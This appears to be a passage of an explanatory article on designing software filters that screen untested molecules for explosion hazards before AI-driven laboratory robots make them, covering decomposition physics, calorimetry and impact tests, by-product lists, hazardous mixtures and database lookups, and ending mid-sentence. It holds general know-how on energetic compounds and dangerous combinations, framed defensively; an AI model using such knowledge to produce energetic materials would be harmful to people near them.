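# Screening Untested Molecules for Explosion Hazards Before Automated Synthesis

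## What an energetic hazard is and what the filter must decide

Some chemical compounds can decompose on their own, without air or any other reagent, and give off heat and gas. An energetic hazard is the danger that a substance does this fast enough, and with enough heat or gas, to burst its container, burn or explode. Energetic hazards are one kind of reactive hazard, which can arise whether or not anyone intended the reaction (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, *Assessing Reactive Hazards*, 2025). Chemical companies manage the danger largely through tests in which they heat, strike or rub a sample and record what happens. Nobody can test a molecule that has not been made, so chemists can examine only its structure, meaning which atoms it contains and how they connect.

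This gap matters more now that software can choose the molecule and a machine can make it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments, and warns that AI scientists could connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Suppose the planner in such a laboratory, often a large language model, proposes a compound that appears in no database, and the robot is free to make it tonight from materials in stock. The filter, the software check that judges a proposed experiment's molecules before any instrument acts, must then catch any explosion hazard, possibly with no person available to consult. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots bake and test new materials past midnight and a sleeping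 graduate student gets an e-mail when something jams. The student can deal with a jam after waking up, but an e-mail about an explosion would arrive too late to prevent it.

### How AI-chosen chemistry reaches the laboratory

In June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company with its own automated chemistry laboratory, published a case in which a language model chose the chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the two companies connected GPT-5.4 to Molecule.one's system, Maria, and gave the model the open-ended goal of improving one of several important reaction classes. The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Human chemists read the few that ranked highest and picked four for testing. One of the four was to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO to the Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalysed reaction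 that medicinal chemists use to join nitrogen to carbon. Maria ran 10,080 reactions on that proposal, and TEMPO raised the yields.

OpenAI reports no accident, but it says the largest human correction to the plan was to avoid dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) as a solvent, because the chemists feared it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Those oxidants included hydrogen peroxide, an organic peroxide and ammonium persulfate (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*). DMSO, a very common solvent, can also decompose explosively by itself. Nichols, Scholtz and Horsch of Dow Chemical point out in *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets* (AIChE, 2025) that the literature documents this hazard well but safety data sheets usually omit it.

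OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* summarises GPT-5.4's reasoning, which included many of the relevant facts. The model first set strong peroxides aside over decomposition or handling concerns. Later it called for venting because hydrogen peroxide can give off gas, and then dropped hydrogen peroxide, partly because it oxidises DMSO. Yet the last plan in the document still runs every condition in DMSO and water, with a different peroxide and a persulfate among the oxidants, and a chemist had to change the solvent. The model's reasons for leaving things out were mostly about data quality, such as variable behaviour in very small wells, though the rewritten summary may omit safety reasoning that did take place.

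Four proposals are few enough for experts to read closely. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, expects cheap automated experiments to let laboratories explore hundreds of plausible ideas in parallel instead of selecting a handful. At that volume, a laboratory cannot count on a chemist happening to notice the solvent.

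### What happens when a molecule decomposes

A molecule stores energy if its atoms could rearrange into something more stable. Most organic compounds release little heat when they rearrange unless they react with air, as when wood burns. Certain groups of atoms, which chemists call explosophores, release much energy when they break down, even without air. A nitro group, one nitrogen bound to two oxygens, supplies oxygen that can burn the carbon and hydrogen in the same molecule. An azide, three nitrogens in a row, readily releases nitrogen gas. A peroxide contains a bond between two oxygens that is roughly half as strong as an ordinary carbon–carbon bond, so it tends to break first.

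The heat of decomposition is the heat that a substance releases when it breaks down, in joules per gram. For scale, bringing a gram of water from room temperature to the boil takes about 330 joules. If a compound releases Q joules per gram and none of the heat escapes, its temperature rises by

ΔT = Q / c

where c is the heat capacity, around 2 joules per gram per degree for many organic compounds. At 1,000 J/g the rise comes to some 500 degrees, enough to boil off any common solvent and burst a closed vial.

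Usually some of the heat does escape, and the outcome depends on a race between two rates:

heat produced per second = m Q A e^(−E/RT)

heat lost per second = h S (T − T₀)

Here m is the mass of the substance, A and E are constants of the decomposition reaction (E is its energy barrier), R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature of the sample, T₀ is that of the surroundings, S is the surface area of the vessel, and h measures how readily heat passes through that surface. Heat loss rises linearly as the sample warms, but heat production rises exponentially, and for many decompositions it doubles or triples with every ten degrees. Above a certain temperature, production exceeds loss and the sample heats itself, which speeds up the reaction further in a process called thermal runaway. The risk grows with the size of the vessel, because a flask of twice the diameter holds eight times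 the material but has only four times the surface. A mixture that stays cool in a tiny well can therefore run away in a litre vessel.

A runaway can start with the intended reaction, which may overheat slightly and warm the mixture enough for the product to start decomposing. The decomposition adds a second and often larger release of heat. Andriani, Pio and colleagues (2025) call runaway a predominant cause of accidents in the chemical industry and decomposition an often overlooked source of its heat.

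In a runaway, the whole sample heats up more or less together. Decomposition can also travel through a material as a front. In a deflagration, hot reacting material heats the next layer until it reacts too. The front moves more slowly than sound does in the material, and much of the damage comes from gas building up in a closed space. In a detonation, a shock wave compresses and heats each layer so abruptly that it reacts almost at once, and the reaction drives the shock. This front moves faster than sound does in the material, commonly at several kilometres per second, and it can shatter even an open vessel.

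### Energy, rate and sensitivity

People often call a compound "unstable" without distinguishing three properties: how much energy it stores, how fast it releases heat and gas once decomposition begins, and how easily decomposition starts. A compound can score high on one of these and low on another.

Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance ingredient, shows that a compound can have enough energy to detonate but low sensitivity, meaning that it is hard to set off. Like the explosive TNT, it has three nitro groups on a benzene ring. Nichols and colleagues report that it can carry a detonation in one version of the United Nations gap test, which sets off an explosive charge near the sample. However, it counts as non-explosive in the standard tests of impact, friction, thermal stability and behaviour on ignition.

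Nichols and colleagues make the same point with four commercially available nitro compounds. They heated each one and recorded the heat it released. The compound with the tallest peak, a boronic acid, is not classified as explosive. Neither is 3,5-dinitrobenzoyl chloride, a common analytical reagent, although it released more than 3,000 J/g. Only 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine is classified as explosive, and its curve did not stand out. The comparison is a little uneven because suppliers sell that compound wet, and the sample was 30% water, which lowers its heat per gram. Even so, nobody could have identified the classified explosive from the size of the heat release.

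The rate of decomposition is another separate property. Triallyl phosphate contains no group that chemists normally associate with explosives, and suppliers generally class it as non-hazardous. When Nichols and colleagues held it between 160 and 180 °C, it showed no reaction at first, then released between 1,000 and 2,000 J/g, with enough gas to burst sample tubes. They suspect that traces of acid catalyse the formation of more acid, which speeds up the reaction. Unexpectedly, the delay was longer at 165 °C than at 160 °C. The team traced this to the age of the sample and the empty space in the container.

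A molecule's structure is the best guide to its stored energy, because that energy depends mainly on which bonds break and which form, and chemists can estimate both from the diagram. Reaction rate also depends on structure, through the energy barrier, but temperature, impurities and confinement affect it too. Sensitivity to impact depends heavily on the size and shape of the solid's crystals, how they pack, and whether they are damp. A filter that uses only structure, with no information about the sample's age, can therefore identify high-energy compounds with some confidence, but structure is much weaker evidence that a compound is hard to set off.

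### What the standard tests measure

Differential scanning calorimetry (DSC) warms a small sealed sample at a steady rate and records the heat it absorbs or releases. The area under a peak gives the heat of decomposition, and the start of the peak gives the onset temperature, at which the test first detects decomposition. The onset temperature varies with the instrument and with the definition of the peak's start. A typical sample weighs only 1 to 5 milligrams, so the instrument maker TA Instruments advises users to combine DSC with larger-scale tests.

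Accelerating rate calorimetry is one such larger test. The instrument holds a few grams of sample in a sealed metal sphere, warms it by a step, waits, and checks whether the sample has started to heat itself. Once self-heating begins, the instrument keeps the surroundings at the sample's temperature so that almost no heat escapes, and records the rise in temperature and pressure. These conditions are close to those of a runaway reaction in a large vessel, and the test often detects decomposition tens of degrees below the DSC onset.

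The falling-weight test measures impact sensitivity. An operator drops a known weight from a known height onto the sample and looks for a flash, a bang or other signs of reaction, then repeats the drop at different energies to find the level below which the sample does not react. In the common European version, each drop uses 40 cubic millimetres of material (some tens of milligrams) and each energy level takes at least six drops, so a full determination can use about a gram. Singh, Dettweiler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explosive Testing and Assessment of In-House Material Standards* that regulators use the impact and friction tests to determine whether a material is too dangerous to transport in the form tested, and use DSC as a screen that can excuse a compound from classification as an explosive.

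All of these tests consume material that, for a new molecule, does not exist yet. In the Chan–Lam project, each well held 28.6 microlitres at 14 millimoles per litre. That is 0.4 micromoles, or about 0.1 milligrams of a typical product if every molecule reacted. One DSC run would need the purified product of at least ten wells. The falling-weight test, which uses a gram, would need ten thousand wells, about as many as the whole project ran. When Rzymkowski and colleagues repeated reactions by hand, they used 0.225 millimoles, more than 500 times the amount in a well. A laboratory can therefore make a compound thousands of times without having enough to test, and then scale it up in one step.

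### The filter's decision and its errors

The filter can approve an experiment, refuse it, or escalate it, which means holding it for review by a qualified person or for a further test. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, use the same three outcomes to review plans for running published syntheses in automated laboratories. One of their cases shows why escalation is needed. A plan calls for a fixed volume of a reagent solution. The reviewer should approve the plan if the certificate for the current bottle gives the right strength, and reject it if the strength is far too low. If the certificate omits the strength, nothing is known to be wrong, so the reviewer should escalate the plan and have someone find out the strength. The distinction matters more in chemistry because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, physical reactions cannot be undone.

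Evidence about the hazards of an untested molecule is always incomplete. A filter that escalated every gap in the evidence would escalate every new compound, making it useless to a laboratory that exists to make them. The filter therefore has to use structure to separate the gaps that matter from those that don't, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A missed hazard, or false negative, is a dangerous molecule that the filter passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a molecule that the filter flags though it is safe to make as planned. The plan matters because a tenth of a milligram of an energetic compound in dilute solution may be harmless, while a gram of a high explosive can seriously injure the person holding it. The right decision for the same structure can therefore change with the planned amount and concentration. How often a filter may make each error depends on the consequences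 of the error as well as on chemistry.

### From the chemist's habits to written rules

Chemists at the bench make much of this judgement without paperwork. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes work on an intermediate for a cancer drug candidate. The chemists suspected that one of their salts was hazardous because its structure included nitro groups. They ran DSC on the salt and on a related acid, 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, that it might produce when it decomposed. The salt passed one common formula for explosion risk but failed a more cautious one on sensitivity to shock. Both formulas marked the acid as a possible explosive. The team had already set out to keep the nitro-bearing part out of the process, and the measurements supported that choice. A chemist with the same suspicion but no calorimeter would make less, keep it in solution,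 put a shield in front of the flask and perhaps ask a colleague.

A machine will follow none of these habits unless someone writes them down. Recognition becomes a list of groups to search for. "Make less" becomes a limit in milligrams for each vessel, along with a maximum concentration and temperature. Asking the colleague down the corridor becomes a named contact and a rule for when to call. A robot spares people from standing beside the flask, but it is poor at noticing trouble. *PREVENT* (2025), a project on mobile laboratory robots, finds relatively few methods that let a robot determine whether it is safe to continue a task; the usual navigation sensors can miss a stray vial or a spill on the floor.

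University laboratories have often managed without written rules too. Mattox, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions*, observe that laboratory synthesis typically lacks the preplanned hazard responses of industrial production, and they developed a form for planning them at a US national research facility. An unwritten limit failed at Texas Tech University in January 2010. Two lead researchers believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams on energetic materials by word of mouth. The US Chemical Safety Board found no formal system for communicating the limit or checking that anyone kept to it, and few of the students it interviewed believed a strict limit existed. Two students made about 10 grams in a single batch, a hundred times the supposed limit. The material detonated, and one of them lost three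 fingers (CSB (2011)).

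## Listing every molecule the experiment could form

A limit in milligrams helps only if the filter applies it to the right molecules, and the molecule named in the plan is one of many in the flask. *A safety letter on tms azide* (Chemjobber, 2014) reprints a letter from chemists whose synthesis of azidotrimethylsilane, a common reagent, exploded, injuring a student and damaging the fume hood. They were not certain of the cause but thought the reaction and isolation had probably generated hydrazoic acid, which detonated in the flask. A list of the chemicals they added and the product they intended to make would not have included hydrazoic acid.

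Some automated checks look only at the main product. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that links scientific programs together. Given phenol and chlorine, the agent predicted 4-chlorophenol and warned that it is toxic. The reaction also releases hydrogen chloride, a corrosive gas, which a check of the main product misses. The plan reviews that Zhang and colleagues tested have a similar gap. Their cases vary the amount of reagent, the vessel's rating, the atmosphere and the cooling, but not what else might form.

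Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD-Imp*, collected 784 impurities that chemists had observed in 229 reactions for making medicines, a median of three per reaction. Only 341 came from side reactions in the step itself. Most of the other 443 came in with the starting materials or from earlier steps, and 101 of them had reacted along the way to form something new. The team searched for papers that mention impurities, so that median may not be typical of chemistry in general. Pharmaceutical chemists also look mainly for what could end up in the medicine, so their papers may omit gases that escape or salts that wash away, though either can matter to safety.

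### Building the list

The filter starts with a list of everything that goes into the vessel: reagents, catalysts, solvents, water, stabilisers and any impurity that builds up in the bottle. The list includes both ions of each salt. Chemistry software often strips the counter-ion from a structure before analysing it, because the counter-ion seldom affects how a drug works, but this can hide an explosion hazard. For example, a harmless amine can form an explosive salt with perchlorate, whose four oxygen atoms can burn the amine's carbon.

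The filter next lists the product and the intermediates, which form along the way and react further. It then balances the equation. Any reagent atom missing from the product must be in a by-product or in unreacted reagent.

Side reactions are harder to foresee, but rules can generate candidates. *ASKCOS* (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source synthesis planner with a module that does this. The module considers less likely products of the main reaction, further reactions of the product, two copies of a molecule joining, solvent attaching to another molecule, and reactions among only some of the ingredients.

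The filter must repeat all of this for the work-up, when the robot quenches leftover reagent, washes the mixture, dries it and evaporates the solvent. Each operation can start a new reaction between what is left and what the robot adds. The filter should also allow for a failed quench. The safety office at the University of Illinois attributes many explosions to incomplete quenching and tells chemists to get the quenching reagent onto every inner surface, including the glass joints. A robot that adds the reagent through one fixed port may miss some of these surfaces.

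The list then carries over to the next step, with every reagent copied forward. This rule is crude but useful, because 217 of the 784 impurities in OPRD-Imp were leftover starting material or reagent.

For each entry, the filter records whether it will be dissolved, solid or gaseous, and the largest mass that could be present:

m = n M / k

Here n is the number of moles of the scarcest ingredient that supplies atoms to the entry, M is the entry's molar mass, and k is the number of molecules of that ingredient used to make one molecule of the entry. The amount actually formed is usually far smaller, but the limit holds even if the reaction does not go as planned.

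### An ordinary amide, worked through

Medicinal chemists make amides, in which a carbonyl group is bound to nitrogen, almost every day. A two-step plan might form an amide by joining benzylamine to N-Boc-phenylalanine, an amino acid whose nitrogen carries a protecting group called Boc, and then remove the Boc group with hydrogen chloride. Neither of the two planned products contains an explosophore.

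An acid and an amine do not join readily by themselves, so the chemist adds a coupling reagent, dicyclohexylcarbodiimide (DCC), and a helper, 1-hydroxybenzotriazole (HOBt). DCC attaches to the acid, HOBt takes its place, and the amine then displaces HOBt. The balanced equation is

acid + amine + DCC → amide + dicyclohexylurea

HOBt comes out as it went in, so it cancels from the equation, but all of it is still in the flask. The full list has about 30 entries:

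| Origin | Coupling | Removal of the Boc group |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | N-Boc-phenylalanine, benzylamine, DCC, HOBt and its water, dichloromethane | Protected amide, hydrogen chloride, dioxane |
| Impurities in the bottle | Dicyclohexylurea in old DCC | Peroxides in old dioxane |
| Intermediates | DCC–acid adduct, HOBt ester, anhydride of two acid molecules | Carbamic acid, tert-butyl cation |
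| Intended product | Protected amide | Amine hydrochloride |
| By-products | Dicyclohexylurea | Isobutene, carbon dioxide |
| Side products | N-acylurea (a dead-end form of the DCC–acid adduct), mirror-image amide, guanidine from DCC and benzylamine, benzylamine–solvent adduct | tert-Butyl chloride |
| Carried over | None | HOBt, dicyclohexylurea, and the N-acylurea and mirror-image amide, which both lose their Boc group |
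| Work-up | Sodium bicarbonate, benzylamine hydrochloride, sodium salts of the acid and of HOBt, carbon dioxide | Whatever evaporation leaves behind |

Dioxane and HOBt stand out among the entries. Dioxane slowly forms peroxides in storage, and evaporation concentrates them. HOBt has three nitrogens in a row, and regulators class it as an explosive when dry, so suppliers ship it with water.

If the robot runs the coupling on one millimole with an equal amount of HOBt, the flask contains 135 milligrams of HOBt. A bicarbonate wash carries most of it into the water. If the robot skips the wash and evaporates the solvent, the HOBt stays behind, diluted by up to 350 milligrams of amide. But if the robot separates the mixture by chromatography and dries every fraction, one vial could contain nearly pure HOBt.

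### From dilute solution to dry solid

HOBt in the flask and HOBt in the dried vial have the same structure, but the hazard differs greatly. Solvent absorbs heat. If a fraction x of the mixture's mass is an energetic compound, and the solvent itself does not react, complete decomposition warms the mixture by

ΔT = x Q / c

where Q is again the heat of decomposition and c the heat capacity. With Q at 2,000 J/g, a 5% solution warms by about 50 degrees and the dry solid by about 1,000. Fifty degrees is still enough to boil some solvents in a warm flask. Solvent also keeps the energetic molecules apart, which makes it harder for decomposition to spread as a front, and a solution has no crystals to strike or rub. The University of Illinois warns that a compound is often most sensitive when pure or dry.

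The hazard from a transient intermediate is also limited because the next reaction consumes it almost as fast as it forms. At a steady rate, the amount present is the rate of formation multiplied by the average lifetime. If a millimole forms each hour and each molecule lasts a minute, the flask never contains more than about 0.02 millimoles. But if the next reaction stalls, perhaps because a pump has failed or the mixture is too cold, the intermediate accumulates, at worst until the whole batch is in that form.

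University safety rules depend on this difference. Illinois gives the example of a diazonium salt, an intermediate in a common method for attaching iodine to a benzene ring. The salt is very dangerous when crystallised, so the university suggests making and consuming it in the same pot. Stanford University's *Information on Azide Compounds* allows some organic azides only as transient intermediates that are never isolated, and tells chemists not to concentrate azide mixtures by rotary evaporation or distillation.

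A robot can break such a rule with one line of its program. *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system driven by a chemical programming language* (2019) introduced the Chemputer, a robot that turns written procedures into a series of standard operations. The robot made three medicines, including the epilepsy drug rufinamide, which took three steps and 38 hours according to Chemistry World. During a run that long, nobody has to check what is in the flask between steps. Evaporation is the obvious way to dry a dissolved intermediate, but filtering off a solid, chilling a solution until crystals form, or blowing gas over a plate of wells can also do it. An open vial can also dry out overnight if the robot's arm jams.

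The filter therefore needs the robot's program as well as the reaction scheme, so that it can track each molecule on the list through every operation and record its highest concentration. If any operation could leave the molecule as a dry solid, the filter should rate its hazard in that form.

### Software that proposes by-products

A chemist can write out 30 entries for a familiar reaction, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of unfamiliar ones needs software for this. Most reaction predictors learn from patents and journals that record little besides the main product. Many write the product as a string of characters, a method that doesn't force the atoms to balance. Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, trained one of these string-writing programs on balanced reaction steps, and still only 31%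 of its predictions conserved all atoms other than hydrogen. A prediction that loses atoms can leave out a by-product.

The team's own model, FlowER, stores the reacting molecules as a table of the electrons in each bond and on each atom. A prediction can move electrons within the table but cannot add or remove any, and the atoms stay fixed. FlowER predicts a reaction one elementary step at a time, so it shows the intermediates. Repeated runs can give different outcomes, which a filter can collect. The team tried FlowER on a hypothetical amide coupling with six sets of reagents, including DCC alone and DCC with HOBt. It predicted the same amide every time, but the by-products and activated intermediates changed with the coupling reagent. Swapping one reagent can therefore add an energetic compound to the list without changing the planned product.

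Other models from 2025 also predict how a reaction proceeds. *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Reactron, which likewise tracks the electrons. *DeepMech* (2025) describes a model that correctly predicted the triphenylphosphine oxide left over from the Appel reaction, a standard way to turn an alcohol into an alkyl halide.

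These models have limitations that matter for safety. FlowER does not explicitly account for temperature or concentration, which often determine whether a side reaction forms only a trace of product or runs away. It was trained on 240 types of reaction, and side reactions are often of less familiar types. In OPRD-Imp, standard software could not name the reaction behind 58% of the side products that formed in the step itself, compared with 19% of the main products, though gaps in the naming system explain part of that difference.

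A low predicted probability is a poor reason to leave a product off the list. In one ASKCOS example, the program gave the top product a probability of 97%, the next 2.7% and the third 0.01%. Tu and colleagues caution that these probabilities track accuracy on average but may not be reliable for a particular result. Until OPRD-Imp appeared, no public dataset allowed a rigorous test of how many real impurities a predictor finds, and the dataset's first release includes no performance scores for any model.

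An earlier approach predicted directly whether a reaction would form something hazardous, without first listing the possible products. In *Predicting potentially hazardous chemical reactions using an explainable neural network*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2021) built a yes-or-no classifier for each of 17 toxic compounds and eight potentially explosive groups. Their data came from US patents and the commercial database Reaxys. They labelled a reaction positive if the target compound or group appeared among the products but not the reactants. For negatives, they used the 10,000 highest-yielding reactions without the target, because high yields leave less room for by-products. The network's input was a record of which small fragments each reactant contained. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each prediction back to the fragments that contributed most, which made the network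 explainable.

On average, the network missed 9% of the positives and wrongly flagged 2% of the negatives. Programs that predict products missed between 47% and 83% of the positives, and retraining one of them on the same data only reduced its miss rate from 83% to 66%. The comparison favours the network because it only had to classify each case as positive or negative, while the other programs had to identify the molecule.

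The explanations also exposed a weakness in the azide classifier, which relied most often on the azide ion. That is sound chemistry, but 98% of the azide-forming reactions in the patent data had sodium azide among the ingredients, which a filter can find without a neural network. The labels are a larger problem. Patents mostly record what chemists meant to make, so the network largely learns from the positives to recognise hazardous groups that someone made on purpose. A positive label also does not mean that anything exploded, since one of the eight groups is the ordinary carbon–carbon double bond. If all eight classifiers erred independently at the average rate, together they would flag about 16% of harmless reactions.

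### Hazards that belong to a mixture

Even with a complete list, a filter that checks each molecule separately can miss dangerous combinations. Sodium azide and other azide salts can react with halogenated solvents such as dichloromethane to form explosive organic azides. Stanford and the University of California, Santa Barbara (*Laboratory Safety Fact Sheet #26*) both warn against the combination. The hazard can arise even if the solvent is used only during work-up. In a letter on the safety website ILPI (2022), industrial chemists discuss a published azide procedure whose work-up may include dichloromethane. They consider the combination too dangerous for a general-purpose laboratory, even with precautions.

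The filter must therefore test pairs of chemicals across the whole program, including solvents added hours later and anything left in shared tubing or a common waste bottle. It should also test each chemical against the materials in the equipment. The University of Illinois warns that azide solutions react with lead, copper, zinc, silver and brass to form heavy metal azides, which are highly sensitive to shock, and a robot's fittings may contain brass.

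Another dangerous pair is DMSO and sodium hydride, a strong base that chemists use to remove protons from other molecules. Neither contains an explosophore, but together they can generate heat and gas, run away and explode. Sheng and Yang (2020), in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents*, note that reports of the danger date from the 1960s and also cover two related solvents, dimethylformamide and dimethylacetamide. Yet four major chemistry journals publish more than 120 papers a year that use these combinations. An AI planner that learned from those papers could easily treat the mixture as normal practice.

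Purdue University's RHEACT tool automates the search for hazardous pairs of chemicals. *Promoting a Safe Laboratory Environment Using the Reactive Hazard Evaluation and Analysis* (Talpade, Ghanekar and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool. The user uploads safety data sheets for up to four reactants, four products and two diluents, and enters the heat of reaction. RHEACT calculates how hot the mixture would get if no heat escaped. It also queries CAMEO Chemicals, a US government database that sorts chemicals into 68 reactive groups, and marks each pair as compatible, incompatible or needing caution. When the team tested sodium azide, hydrochloric acid and water, the data sheets showed no flammability or reactivity concerns for any single ingredient, but the table of pairs showed that combining them was dangerous.

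Ten ingredients make 45 pairs, which a computer can check at once. They also make 120 sets of three, but CAMEO makes no predictions for those. A more serious gap for untested molecules is that RHEACT's table omits any chemical CAMEO does not list. A new compound would be missing, and a user could mistake the lack of warnings for approval. A filter could instead assign the compound to reactive groups based on its structure, and escalate if none fits.

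RHEACT also depends on the user to supply the side reactions. In 2007 a runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Florida, possibly after the solvent, diglyme, began to decompose in the presence of sodium. When Talpade and colleagues entered that decomposition as a side reaction, RHEACT calculated that the mixture would get hot enough to start it. T2's owners had not known about the reaction, so they could not have entered it.

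Accident reports can fill some of these gaps. CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues chemical substances, runs the Chemical Safety Library, a free database of hazardous reactions from industrial, academic and government laboratories. The library focuses on reactions between two or more reagents, according to *Pistoia Alliance Chemical Safety Library* (2023), from the society's safety division, DCHAS. Laboratories can search the library by name or structure, or download it into their own software.

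*Chemical Safety Library (CSL)* (Yuan and Whittick, 2023) describes the incident that inspired the library, in which chemists at Bristol Myers Squibb found that a preparation from a patent consistently caught fire. The reaction gives off hydrogen, and powdered sodium borohydride dissolves too fast to keep the reaction under control. Pellets dissolve slowly enough. Powder and pellets have the same structural formula, so the filter's list also needs to include the physical form of each reagent.

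The library had 138 records by spring 2020 and more than 500 by 2024, while the patent data that Kim, Gu and colleagues used covers about 3.8 million reactions. A match is a good reason to escalate, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that a mixture is safe.

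## Checking hazard databases and safety data sheets

The easiest check on any chemical is to look it up. Regulators and suppliers have classified tens of thousands of commercial chemicals by hazard, and a program can search their records in seconds. The lookup is more useful for a plan's reagents and solvents, which laboratories buy, than for the planned product, which may have no record.

### What the records contain

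Most hazard records follow the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme that sorts hazardous chemicals into classes and gives each class standard warnings. Explosives are one class, but other classes also cover compounds that can decompose violently. Self-reactive substances can release a lot of heat as they decompose, even without air. Organic peroxides and desensitised explosives, which have been wetted or diluted to make them harder to set off, each have their own class.

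A search for the word "explosive" can miss some hazardous compounds. AIBN, a common reagent for starting polymerisations, releases nitrogen and a lot of heat when it decomposes. European regulators class it as self-reactive, but its standard warning is "Heating may cause a fire". A filter should search for the codes of all the relevant hazard classes instead of a keyword.

GHS classes also depend on how a substance behaves in tests, often in the form a supplier ships, and not only on how much energy it stores. This is why 3,5-dinitrobenzoyl chloride is not classed as explosive despite its large release of heat. Even a correct record with no explosive warning may therefore give the filter little information about what would happen if a robot overheated the compound.

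Software usually gets GHS classes from PubChem, a free US National Institutes of Health database that accepts automated queries. The other main source is the safety data sheet, which suppliers provide with hazardous products. Of its 16 standard sections, the second gives the hazard classes, the ninth may give a decomposition temperature, and the tenth covers stability and conditions to avoid. Because a data sheet describes a particular product, it can show, for example, how much water the supplier has added to HOBt. But suppliers write their own data sheets and can leave out a well-documented hazard, as has happened with DMSO.

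The filter first converts each structure to a standard identifier, so that two drawings of the same molecule give the same result. It then finds the CAS number, which CAS assigns to each registered substance, with separate numbers for different salts and hydrates. It uses these identifiers to retrieve the GHS codes and the data sheet. Finally, it compares any decomposition temperature it finds with the highest temperature in the robot's program.

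### How chemistry agents use the lookup

An early example is *ChemCrow* (2023), which gave a large language model a set of chemistry tools, including three for safety. One compares a molecule's CAS number with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. It runs automatically whenever a user asks how to make a molecule, and a match stops the agent. Another retrieves data from PubChem, which a language model turns into a summary that includes the risks to the operator. The first tool would not stop an explosive compound that is missing from the weapons lists, and the second depends on what PubChem contains.

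*SciToolAgent* also includes a lookup for explosiveness. The agent writes the predicted product as a SMILES string (a line of text that encodes the structure), converts it to a CAS number, and uses that number to retrieve safety information from PubChem. A molecule that nobody has made usually has no CAS number, so the procedure fails at the conversion, before the agent retrieves any hazard information.

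Such lookups have since become a standard feature. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* describes a commercial chemistry agent, first released in May 2025, that can plan syntheses, predict reaction outcomes, and check GHS classes.

A lookup protects a laboratory only if the robot cannot start without it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out an architecture for self-driving laboratories that enforces checks of this kind. The AI planner submits a request, the system reserves the equipment, and a simulation runs the experiment. The system then tests the result against a set of safety limits, and only then can the robot act. Any failure aborts the request. Each limit is a function of the state of the laboratory, x, and the experiment can proceed only if

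c(x) ≤ 0

for every one of them. Some limits concern temperature or pressure and others chemical compatibility. A GHS screen for explosives fits this scheme as one more function, perhaps with the value 1 for a compound in a relevant class and −1 for any other. The architecture can then make sure that the robot obeys the limit, but it can't tell whether −1 was the right value for a compound with no record. Whoever writes the function has to decide that.

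Other laboratories have strong controls on their robots but no chemical check. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that chose which human-prepared samples to measure in a screen of oxidants, including hydrogen peroxide and ammonium persulfate. The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample that was already waiting. None of the refusals concerned a chemical hazard, because the software's checks only control which actions reach the instrument.

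Liu and colleagues suggest filling this gap with El Agente Seguro ("the safe agent"), a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues, including several of the same Toronto researchers, introduced in June 2026. It could assess the hazards of a planned experiment before a researcher approves the limits within which the laboratory's agent may work. That is a sensible time for the check because a person is already looking at the plan, but the plan can change afterwards. In the Toronto campaign, the researcher wanted more measurements about 20 minutes after approving the limits. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. An earlier hazard assessment would not cover a reagent added in the same way, so the filter should repeat its lookup whenever the list of chemicals changes.

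### When there is no record

The main flaw of a database check is that it can treat untested molecules as safe, and a programmer can easily introduce this flaw without meaning to. If a filter approves a molecule unless its record contains a relevant hazard class, it will approve molecules with empty records.

An absent record says nothing about a new molecule, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of danger after the lookup = odds before × P(no record | dangerous) / P(no record | harmless)

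A lookup for an untested molecule finds nothing whether the molecule is dangerous or harmless. The probability of finding nothing is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the molecule is dangerous don't change. For a solvent that laboratories have used for decades, the lack of an explosive classification is weak evidence of safety, because somebody would probably have noticed a serious hazard.

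A compound can also have a database entry without a hazard record. PubChem has entries for more than 100 million compounds, but many entries contain little more than a structure and some calculated properties. By comparison, the benchmark by Xu, Cao and colleagues discussed below draws on 42,275 compounds that the European Chemicals Agency identifies as hazardous under GHS.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar flaw in a system that uses several language models to review synthesis plans. Specialist models produced objections, and a final program discarded any objection it could not link to a specific piece of evidence. If no objections were left, it approved the plan. In one case, the program approved a plan that the model weighing the specialists' reports had rejected. An objection that a compound has no test data is especially likely to be discarded, because there is no document to link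 it to.

The obvious remedy is to escalate whenever information is missing, but a reviewer can easily overdo it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each system's escalations separated plans with a missing fact from plans with full support:

J = P(escalate | fact missing) − P(escalate | plan supported)

A single strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.6 percentage points, so it escalated sound plans almost as often as incomplete ones. The committee of specialists scored −16.7. ChemTriage, which links each requirement to the records that support it, scored 23.1. A filter that escalates every empty lookup would score zero on new molecules, because it would escalate dangerous and harmless ones alike.

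The filter therefore needs more than two possible results from a lookup:

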